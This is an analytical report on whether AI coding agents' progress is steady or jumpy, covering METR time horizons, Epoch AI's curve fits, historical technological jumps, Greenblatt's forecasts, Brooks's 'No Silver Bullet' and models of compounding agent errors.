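New tasks have not solved the problem for long. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Most of the new estimates stayed within the old confidence intervals, but by its progress report for February, METR (2026) already considered the enlarged set nearly saturated. In March, METR also corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Models gain that much in about five weeks at the current pace, so the correction hardly matters for a trend over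 years, but it could matter for judging one release.

The series also has gaps. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, because some were no longer available and the oldest would have needed changes to the scaffold. It also measures some new models late and skips others. A missing model can make the next one look like a jump, because two releases' worth of progress appears at once.

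The human times are another source of error. METR defines a task's length as the average time of the people who completed it, and treats this as exact even if only a few people tried and others failed. For some tasks nobody succeeded, so METR estimated the time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how these uncertainties affect the time horizons. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

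The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, which leaves the growth from one model to the next unchanged. It also weakens one of Witkin's objections, that METR timed too few people and drew them from its own circle. If the testers are unusually fast or slow on all tasks, the horizons are wrong but the trend can still be right.

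ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that varies with task length. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest programmers, those tasks would have taken an ordinary professional longer than METR recorded, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. METR has data that could test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it. The analysis is also new, and an AI wrote nearly all of its code, so someone else needs to check it.

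The ECI is a second way to measure the pace. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so the two rates are equivalent to doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's recent figures. Some agreement is to be expected, because the rule is based on models that are in both series.

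The two records differ more on single releases. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range METR could measure, which many people took as a break in the trend, but Marcus points out that it was not far off trend on the ECI. Either Mythos was better at software than at everything else, or METR's chart exaggerated the gain. The pattern of progress may also differ for models the public never sees. The speed-up at Anthropic suggests so, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

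### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A steeper trend is easy to see in a chart once someone has suggested it, and a curve that is free to bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results that weren't used to fit them.

Epoch AI used four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, which turns a constant doubling time into a straight line. The third was an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school competition problems to research-level ones. The index uses a standard statistical model from educational testing, in which the probability that AI model i answers question j correctly is σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates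 strong models from weak ones. The function σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1, which is 50% when the model's ability equals the question's difficulty. This method allows a fair comparison between models that were given different tests. The fourth measure was a similar index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants adjusted to fit the data.

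| Curve | Formula | What it means for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | The rate never changes |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | The level and the rate can both change |
| Bent line | A line with at most one bend | The rate changes once, without a step |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
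| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | The rate rises at a speed set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | The rate rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024.

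For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to results up to June 2024 and measured how well each one predicted scores over the next six months. It then added one result at a time, repeating the fit and the test until the data ran out. The curve with the smallest average error was judged the best. Epoch AI chose the six-month span in advance so that it could not pick the one that gave the most striking answer. It also prepared the data in four ways, for instance by including only record-setting models or by including every main release from the three largest companies.

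With so few models, one unusual release could change which curve ranked first. Epoch AI therefore left out one result at a time, or a tenth of the period at a time where it used daily values, and checked whether the ranking changed. A curve counted among the best if it ranked first in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate method, not a formal statistical test.

On the ECI, the METR horizons and the mathematics index, a single straight line did clearly worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. The reasoning split did best overall, showing a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on at least one measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

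WeirdML, which tests coding, showed no acceleration, and a straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent RL on such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration on other measures may have come from models getting better at using tools and correcting themselves over many attempts, both of which coding agents rely on. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might have gone undetected.

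Progress sped up on three of the four measures, which is strong evidence of acceleration in software and mathematics. The evidence is weaker than that count might suggest, though, because the three measures cover many of the same models and similar skills. They also concentrate on tasks that a program can score automatically, which suit RL best, and Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much.

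Another problem with the winning curve is that it relies on knowing which models are reasoning models, and there were none in June 2024. A forecaster then could have extended the old line or guessed at a smooth acceleration, but could not have drawn the second line. The curve therefore describes the past well but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the jump. It is also the only one of the eight curves that can contain a step, so the test could not have found a step at any other point.

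### When the trend changed

An independent analysis of METR's record-setting models placed the steepening of the trend in spring 2024, which suggests that reasoning models, which arrived that September, did not cause it. The analyst found that two lines joined by a bend fitted the data better than a single line, even after a penalty for each extra parameter. To test the result, the analyst repeated the fit thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median date for the bend was late April 2024, and 95% of the trials put it before the middle of May. Several models without reasoning were already on the faster line.

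Epoch AI had found a similar date using its own index, on which the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The two results are not fully independent, because they come from much the same models, but Epoch's result is still good reason to think the early date is not just a quirk of METR's tasks.

The exact date of the bend is still uncertain. A reader with long experience of this kind of fitting warned that the position of a bend is often unstable, especially when the two slopes are similar. The trials partly support this. The bend fell between February and early May 2024 in half of them, but at the start of 2023 or earlier in 5%.

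The method can also date a change too early if the change included a sudden jump, because it fits two lines that have to meet. Suppose that horizons doubled every seven months until September 2024, immediately gained one extra doubling, and then doubled every three and a half months. The steeper line through the later models would be one doubling above the older line in September. It gains one doubling on the older line every seven months, so the two lines would meet in February 2024, and the method could date the change to then.

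This may reconcile the two accounts, but it doesn't explain why models without reasoning were already doing so well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software that some people suspected Anthropic had already trained it with RL on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI accepts that the line between reasoning and non-reasoning models is blurred. Within a few months, developers began to use more RL, let models spend more computation on each answer, and trained them to write out their working. The analyst behind the earlier date later drew separate trend lines for the two kinds of model. The result looked like good evidence that reasoning was responsible, but the heavier use of RL at the same time could also have been the cause.

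In the first table, the ECI rose by 12 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, in less than six months. At the rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year, it would have risen by about 4. The other 8 points or so would be a jump worth about one year of progress at the old rate. If the faster trend had already begun in April, the expected rise was about 7 points, which leaves a jump of about 5 points, or around four months of progress at the faster rate. So even the best candidate for a recent jump in AI was worth about a year of progress at most, and a steeper trend may account for most of it.

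### Jumps in other technologies

Much larger jumps do happen. AI Impacts, which had earlier judged them to be very rare, expanded its search to 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers projected each trend's earlier records forward along a line or an exponential curve and looked for new records at least ten years ahead of that projection. They called a jump robust if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

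AI Impacts found ten robust jumps that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five that each equaled between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess at the earlier trend, but those trends were too unclear to make the events remarkable. AI Impacts concluded that large jumps are more common than it had thought, but still not very common.

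One of the ten was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Passenger ships had become gradually faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919 in a converted bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' aeroplane could already reach 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed that liners averaged only around 1909, but early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet and the crossing needed about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes improved steadily over the next sixteen years, but this did not affect the record for the fastest crossing until they could fly far enough to make it. Anyone who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming.

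High-temperature superconductors came with much less warning. A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, had to be cooled to about 4 degrees above absolute zero. The record temperature rose slowly over the following decades, and physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out anything much above 30 degrees. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around 30 degrees. A related material worked above 90 degrees the following year, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The 1986 discovery opened up a new family of materials, and progress was much faster once researchers began exploring it.

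AI Impacts noticed that jumps and changes of pace often go together. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these, a sharp change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a breakthrough in coding agents is less likely to be a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, and a jump would be a reason to expect more fast progress. The 2024 change would fit the pattern if it included a jump.

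The sample is a poor basis for a precise rate, however. AI Impacts looked at some trends because people had suggested they might contain jumps, which should make jumps look too common, although it also found many where it had not been looking for them. The study gives no yearly rate, and one would be hard to derive because the trends cover such different lengths of time. The record for buildings covers thousands of years, while the one for superconductors covered only 75 years before its jump.

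The results also depend on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which is closer to how warships had been growing. Researchers face the same choice with AI, where Epoch AI found that several curves predict almost equally well.

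Some of the jumps were on measures that few people had been trying to improve. During the First World War, a German gun built to shell Paris sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was about 1 mile. AI Impacts suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, because it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. By contrast, several of the world's richest companies are competing to make coding agents more reliable, so they are less likely to have left a large, easy improvement unused for years.

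### Estimating a rate for AI

AI's own history is a closer comparison for coding agents than ships and bridges are, but it offers very few cases. Greenblatt counts perhaps two massive breaks in the past twenty years or so. One is deep learning at scale, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, which took off in 2012 when the network AlexNet beat its rivals at recognising images. He is less sure about the other, the scaling up of generative pretraining, which began with GPT-1 in 2018. He thinks reasoning models and larger-scale reinforcement learning made progress somewhat faster than the trend in 2025 but did not cause a massive break.

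Two breaks in twenty years is an average of one every ten years. If breaks arrive at random at a constant yearly rate r, the chance of at least one in the next t years is 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ. With r = 0.1, this is about 10% for one year and 26% for three. Excluding generative pretraining would leave one break in twenty years, while adding reasoning models to the two would make three, or about one every seven years.

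| Breaks counted in 20 years | Average gap | Chance within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | 10 years | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | about 7 years | 14% | 36% |

The true uncertainty is greater than these rows suggest, because even an undisputed count of two breaks could be due to luck. With a standard 95% interval, two breaks in twenty years are consistent with a rate between about one every 80 years and one every three, which puts the chance of a break within three years between about 4% and 66%. The eight years since GPT-1 do little to narrow this range, because at one break every ten years, a gap of at least eight years would occur 45% of the time.

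The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is questionable. Companies now spend far more on AI research than they did in 2012, which could make breaks more frequent. But as more resources go into ordinary progress, an advance has to be larger to stand out from it. The calculation cannot show which effect is stronger.

The 26% figure covers AI as a whole, and most of it would not be a breakthrough in the reliability of coding agents. AlexNet transformed image recognition, but today's coding agents came more than a decade later. Generative pretraining made them possible, but a year after GPT-1, GPT-2 could still manage only two-second tasks. Another break like either of these might take years to affect how often an agent's code needs checking, or might mainly benefit a different field, such as robotics.

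The chance of an advance that matters for coding agents could be higher than 26%, because Greenblatt counted only massive breaks. An advance that put coding agents just one year ahead of their trend would change how companies use them, and advances of that size are presumably more common than massive ones. A method that made agents much more consistent could put them that far ahead without changing the rest of AI.

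The arrival of reasoning models is the closest thing to a test of how much a general advance in AI improves reliability. In the Princeton study, those models gained less in reliability than in accuracy.

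## Why might many separate advances add up to a steady trend?

Many separate advances can add up to a steady trend, even if they come irregularly, as long as none is very large compared with the total. In that case, a promising new method is weak evidence that progress is about to speed up, because equally promising methods produced the progress so far. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this argument in 2025. It is a good reason to doubt predictions of a sudden jump, but it helps much less in predicting how steep the trend will be, and Greenblatt underestimated the progress of early 2026.

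### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt was answering people who thought that AI companies had scaled up RL with poor training tasks and that good tasks would soon make models far more capable. His argument has four steps.

1. Past progress in AI came from many hard-won advances, and a lot of them looked to insiders like enough to push progress above its trend.
2. Added together, those advances produced only the trend. Without them, progress would have slowed.
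3. The line therefore stays straight only if new advances keep coming. They have kept coming because companies have put exponentially growing effort into finding them.
4. Anyone who extends the line is already assuming more advances, so a promising new one is no reason by itself to expect faster progress.

Greenblatt calls such advances "priced in", a finance term for news that a share price already reflects. By the same logic, it would be a bad sign if researchers had no promising ideas. Insiders can also mislead outsiders without meaning to, because an advance worth three months of progress feels huge to the people who made it.

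The argument depends on how many advances there are and how much they differ in size. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of n independent advances, and the size of each typically varies by as much as its average. The year's total then typically varies by 1/√n of its average. With 100 advances, that is 10%, or about a third of a doubling in a year expected to bring three. With four advances, it is 50%, or one and a half doublings, and the trend would look jumpy. The variations also don't average out if one advance can outweigh all the others, or if one discovery leads to many more, as happened with superconductors.

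Greenblatt thinks massive breakthroughs do happen, perhaps once a decade, and that progress could also fade because researchers run out of ideas. He claims only that any particular promising advance probably isn't a massive breakthrough.

### The price of better training tasks

An RL environment whose tests miss a bug can reward code that contains it. Good environments take skilled work to build, and Greenblatt estimated how much of that work companies could afford. He put OpenAI's 2025 spending at perhaps $30 billion and Anthropic's at about $6 billion. A twentieth of those amounts would be $1.5 billion for OpenAI and $300 million for Anthropic. The table shows what $1 billion would buy.

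| Price of one environment | Number for $1 billion |
|---|---|
| $100 (about an hour of a decent software engineer's time) | 10 million |
| $1,000 | 1 million |
| $10,000 | 100,000 |

Greenblatt also compared the price of an environment with the cost of using it. In training, a model might attempt a hard coding task 100 to 1,000 times at 10 cents to $1 per attempt, for a total of $10 to $1,000 in computation. A company that spends that much running an environment could reasonably spend a similar amount building it.

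One reader thought the attempts would cost more. An attempt that produces 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) costs $7.50 at $15 per million tokens. If the company uses the environment five times, with 64 attempts each time, the total is $2,400. Companies presumably pay less than list price for their own computing, but the higher figure would justify much more careful work on each environment.

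Even a company with $1 billion can't get a million good environments at once. Engineers have to build them, usually in batches of similar tasks, and it takes time to learn what makes an environment good. Greenblatt therefore expected better environments to contribute to progress over several years. He thought they had already caused a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, which would make them part of the trend that forecasters were extending.

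### Three reasons to expect a jump anyway

Better environments would bring a jump only if companies had badly neglected them, and Greenblatt saw little public evidence of that. One objection is that companies may have only just started to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come in 2025. Greenblatt replied that companies would have to take the extra effort away from other work that was probably almost as useful, and that they have always shifted their priorities in this way.

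This reply assumes that companies notice good opportunities quickly, but the history of chatbots suggests they can be slow to exploit them. One reader pointed out that Anthropic needed about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI after ChatGPT, and Google needed more than two years. At that pace, companies would learn to do RL well in 2026 or 2027. The strong models of 2026 fit this prediction, although outsiders can't tell how much of their improvement came from better RL environments.

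Progress might also jump when AI systems can build their own environments, but Greenblatt expected a gradual change because AI would help people build mediocre environments well before it could build good ones alone. He guessed that a new kind of environment takes an engineer a few days to build, so a model would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours. He thought that was about three years away.

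That now looks too slow. The 80% horizon had reached about 4 hours by early 2026, and if it kept doubling every four months, it would pass 24 hours in early 2027. But task length isn't the only obstacle. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt notes that it is hard to check whether an environment is good, and unclear how much harm flawed ones do. Agents are weakest at work that is hard to check, so people may need to inspect the environments for some time after agents can write them.

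The last reason to expect a sudden jump is that companies may be botching their training runs and would leap ahead if they stopped. Greenblatt agrees that they make many mistakes, but he expects the mistakes to continue and to slow progress about as much as they do now. This is because companies get only one or a few attempts at the largest scale, often on new hardware, and by the time they have learned to train well at that scale, they are moving to a bigger one.

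He also thinks fixing them would bring only a limited gain. Researchers measure such gains in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the methods. A fourfold increase equals about half a year of progress. Mistakes are unlikely to set a company back further than that, because a company losing more could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved its problems. At the recent pace, half a year of progress would raise a 3-hour horizon to about 8 hours. Users would notice that, but it is only half the one-year step that would count as a trend break for coding agents.

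Greenblatt was also doubtful about a new verification method that OpenAI had reportedly developed. He estimated that it was worth less than three months of progress for coding agents.

### Sudden ideas and gradual results

Even a very good idea may improve performance only gradually, because putting it into practice takes money and work. For example, a computer sorting a million items in random order makes about 250 billion comparisons if it inserts them into place one at a time. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, makes about 20 million, so on paper it is more than 10,000 times better.

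But both methods were written up for computers in 1945, when no computer could hold a million items. Machines had also been sorting punched cards by another fast method since the 1890 American census. By the time anyone needed to sort a million items on a computer, the faster method was already old, so nobody experienced a ten-thousandfold jump. In an online exchange about such cases, one participant guessed that about 10% of progress on algorithms people care about comes from big jumps and the rest from fairly smooth improvement.

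Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, disagreed about how far this pattern applies to AI. Christiano, Ngo and colleagues continued their debate in 2021, over whether AI would transform the world gradually or all at once. Christiano expected gradual progress because it usually takes a lot of work to turn an idea into something valuable, and because the more valuable the result would be, the more people are already working on it. The Wright brothers could invent the aeroplane almost alone because their first one was nearly useless, and by the time aeroplanes became important, an industry was improving them.

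Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but he thought Christiano needed further premises to conclude that progress will be gradual. If powerful AI costs $100 billion, progress will be gradual only if several companies invest $10 billion first and already get much of the benefit. Yudkowsky argued that neither has to happen, because sometimes 20 or 200 people are enough, a core research team often gains little from growing past 50, and there may be no earlier version that does a similar job less well.

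Rob Bensinger supported Yudkowsky with the example of the atomic bomb. Building one took rare materials and a huge project, but only because of the physics. If the physics had been different, a lone scientist might have built one, and nobody in 1800 could have ruled that out by studying how slowly ships and buildings had grown. However much money and talent a field attracts, an undiscovered fact can still surprise the people working in it.

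Rohin Shah defended the use of past cases. If one technology in twenty had a sudden, enormous effect, he would start from a probability of about 5% for the next one. He would raise that estimate if he learned something specific about the technology, for example that it relied on entirely new physics. Shah saw nothing comparable in AI, which he expected to improve by scaling up existing methods. Bensinger thought human intelligence was a specific reason to raise the estimate, since it had already transformed the world once.

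Yudkowsky's premises are easier to defend for coding agents than for the more powerful AI he had in mind. Several companies have already spent billions of dollars, and existing agents finish tasks that take people many hours. This makes gradual progress more likely. But Bensinger's point still applies, because there may be a cheap way to make agents consistent that no one has found yet.

Greenblatt counts two massive breaks in AI's recent history, AlexNet and generative pretraining, and they are evidence for both sides. A reader of his argument noticed that both depended on hardware. AlexNet's creators trained it on graphics processors, which suited neural networks far better than ordinary processors, and generative pretraining took off when companies paid for thousands of processors at once. Generative pretraining fits Christiano's view well, but AlexNet fits it less well because three people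 built it with two gaming graphics cards. But they were working at a university on a method that few companies had invested in, and neglected methods are harder to find now.

### "No Silver Bullet"

In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1986) made a similar argument about software. He predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive, or their software ten times as reliable, within a decade. But he thought a disciplined effort to develop and spread many smaller innovations should bring a tenfold improvement.

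Brooks divided the difficulties of programming into two kinds. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as a language that makes programmers manage the computer's memory by hand. Essential difficulties come from the software itself, and include working out exactly what a program should do, designing it so that its parts fit together, and testing the design. If accidental difficulties take up a fraction *a* of the work, removing them all makes the work 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Removing them can therefore make the work ten times as fast only if they take up at least nine tenths of it.

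Brooks doubted that separate advances would still add up to a steady trend. Most observers credited high-level programming languages, the best earlier innovation, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, but he expected later tools to have less accidental complexity left to remove. *Against essential and accidental complexity*, an essay that rejects this reasoning, points out that Brooks considered at least half of programming work essential, meaning that tools can't remove it. If he was right, all future tools together could at most double productivity.

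Programmers disagree about whether the limit applies to coding agents. *Let's talk about LLMs*, an April 2026 essay by a professional programmer, argues that it does. It cites Brooks's earlier estimate that coding takes a sixth of the time on a software project. If so, an agent that wrote code instantly would make the project 1.2 times as fast. Another programmer, writing for O'Reilly, reports enormous productivity gains from agents but agrees that the essential difficulties remain.

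The essay from April also cites reliability figures from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic checks on other companies' code. CircleCI found that only 70.8% of attempts to add changes to the main version of a project succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years and below the 90% it recommends. A team that makes five changes a day would have about three failures every two days at 70.8%, compared with one at 90%. Repairs to the main version also took 13% longer than a year earlier.

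These figures cover whole teams, whose members use agents of varying quality and may be attempting more changes than before, so they are poor evidence of how reliable the agents are. But they suggest that a team can produce code faster without its software becoming more dependable.

Brooks's formula limits tools that only remove accidental difficulties. A coding agent can also propose a design, write tests and ask its user what is missing from a request, all of which Brooks called essential work. The limit would disappear if agents became good enough at this work, but so far they seem to be improving at it more slowly. Redwood Research describes their judgement on less clear-cut decisions as poor in many domains and improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents.

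Brooks was also writing about the reliability of finished software. His argument doesn't rule out a tenfold improvement in an agent's reliability, such as going from failing one well-specified task in five to failing one in fifty. But the agent's users might not see a tenfold drop in problems, because an agent that follows a flawed request exactly will still produce a flawed program. Brooks observed that even a perfect proof of a program's correctness shows only that the program meets its specification, and he thought the specification was the hardest part to get right.

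### Which trend to extend

Greenblatt's argument depends on comparing new advances with a trend, and the trend changed in 2024. Starting from GPT-4's 4 minutes, the old rate of one doubling every seven months would have brought the best model to about 4 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours. Someone who treated every advance since GPT-4 as part of the old trend would have made a prediction nine or ten times too low, although probably no single release was a full year ahead of the trend.

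It is also unclear how long the faster trend can last without new advances. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of companies' computing budgets. A company that uses 1% of its computation for RL can increase that tenfold without buying more hardware, but one that already uses half cannot. If this is right, RL gave a temporary boost, and companies need further advances of similar value just to keep the horizon growing tenfold a year. METR's figures had shown no slowdown by November 2026.

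A new method could therefore fit the trend since 2024 and still be well above the older one. One reader objected to relying on the recent trend because it was noisy and only about two years old, whereas computer chips grew steadily more powerful for decades. He thought progress was more likely to slow down by 2027 than to speed up. He was at least right that a short trend is weak evidence about the next few years.

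### Greenblatt's forecasts

Greenblatt has published enough forecasts to test his expectation of steady progress. In July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, he predicted that it would have a horizon of 2.75 hours. He started from the 1.5-hour horizon of OpenAI's earlier model o3. One doubling in the four months between the releases would give 3 hours, and he lowered this partly because of early reports about GPT-5. He said a horizon of more than 6 hours would be a large jump and would suggest that fast progress would continue.

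When GPT-5 came out, METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, a little below the forecast. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR revised the figure to about 3 hours 34 minutes, a little above the forecast. Both misses are small relative to METR's error bars, which METR says have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction. Both figures are also well short of 6 hours, so the forecast passed its most important test. A later OpenAI coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on the older tasks, which METR called "on-trend".

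Greenblatt had been more optimistic at the start of 2025, when he thought the growth of RL might raise the horizon to 8 hours by August. After GPT-5 he lowered his probability that AI would soon be able to do all AI research and development without people, then raised it again in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 25% | RL might grow fast and bring rapid progress |
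| August 2025 | about 15% | GPT-5 and other models brought no very large jump |
| April 2026 | just under 30% | Several models in a row beat his expectations |

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were the first models to beat his expectations. This didn't change his mind much, because some releases are bound to land above a steady trend. But then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations too, and the next versions of Codex probably did as well. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, and now expected it to be faster. His other reasons for the change, published by Redwood Research, include an expected increase in the computation used for training and his finding that agents could already complete some very large tasks if the results were easy to check.

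In August 2025, Greenblatt predicted that the 50% horizon would double about every 170 days for about the next two years, reaching two weeks of work around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about one working week is one doubling short of that. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, agents will reach two weeks in January 2027, a year ahead of his forecast. He was right that progress would continue without an enormous jump, but he badly underestimated its speed.

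His forecast for work inside AI companies may prove more accurate. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, he expected that by early 2027 agents would succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a full day for a skilled research engineer with little background on the task. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026. If the ratio of successes to failures keeps growing as fast as it has since March, they will reach 50% around February 2027. Full-day tasks are at the harder end of the four-to-eight-hour range, so his forecast could prove right or wrong.

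Greenblatt's forecasts about automation are harder to judge, because they depend on more than the time horizon. In the comments on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a reader calculated that the newer trend would have agents completing month-long tasks at 80% success only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had estimated after GPT-5, yet he had moved his median date for full automation two years earlier. He replied that he also now expected faster progress. That may be reasonable, but the change in the trend then accounts for only part of the revision, and the rest is judgement. Greenblatt says his probabilities are unstable when he thinks them over.

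### What would count against a steady trend

A single release could refute the expectation of steady progress if it landed a year or more ahead of the trend and later releases confirmed the jump. Greenblatt set a smaller test of this kind in advance, with a 6-hour threshold for GPT-5. A gradual speed-up is harder to count against that expectation, because forecasters can fit a new line to the latest results and call them on trend. Anyone who argues for steady progress should therefore say which doubling time they are using and how large a miss would change their mind.

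People can also reject an alternative to the steady trend too soon. When METR published its results for GPT-5, the forum user tdko called the model's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. The curve was far too high for that date, when Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours a few months later.

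## Can a small fall in the error rate produce a large jump in finished work?

Yes, if "small" is measured in percentage points. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right can work about ten times as long before it is likely to fail as one that gets 99% right. But cutting errors by 90% is a large improvement by most other standards, and the arithmetic doesn't imply that it will happen suddenly. Better reasons to expect something like a jump are that agents are learning to catch their own mistakes and that users get much more out of an agent once they can stop checking its work.

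### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of earlier steps. The agent then finishes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time.

The 50% horizon, counted in steps, is the n at which pⁿ equals one half. For a small error rate e = 1 − p, this is roughly 0.69/e, or 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 690 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so for the horizon to double every four months, the error rate must halve in the same time. A year's progress at this pace in a single release, which would count as a trend break for coding agents, would require the error rate to fall to an eighth of its previous value, for example from 1% to 0.125%.

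Progress looks more dramatic to someone who watches a single task. The table shows the chance of finishing two tasks if the error rate halves every four months.

| Month | Errors per step | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 8 | 1% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 0.25% | 78% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.125% | 88% | 29% |

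The success rate on the shorter task rises from very low to fairly high in 20 months, while the rate on the longer task barely changes in the first year. A benchmark of tasks of similar length would show the same sudden rise, even though the error rate fell at a constant pace.

### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't come in equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured task length in minutes of human working time. His model assumes that each agent has a constant hazard rate, so the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of work, given none so far, is the same throughout the task. The chance of success then halves each time the task grows by the agent's 50% horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing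 a two-day task.

In this model, the horizon at success rate p is ln p / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon, which gives the fractions below. The last column shows how long each horizon would take to reach the present 50% horizon if all of them doubled every four months.

| Success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 7 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 11 months |
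| 99% | about 1/70 | 2 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | a little over 3 years |

If Ord's model were right and the trend continued, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length two years after reaching 50%, without needing a breakthrough.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a good test of Ord's model because its two published horizons are so far apart. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so under Ord's model its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes. It was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon instead of 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI in Ord's data, came much closer, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) put the 80% horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% ones, so Ord's model already overestimated reliability somewhat before Opus 4.5.

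### Why Opus 4.5 doesn't fit

One likely cause is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose Opus 4.5 had a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. Its hazard would be constant on each task, but over the whole set its 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its 50% horizon 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly what METR found. These two groups are hypothetical, and many other mixtures would fit as well. Ord mentioned the problem in a footnote to his original paper.

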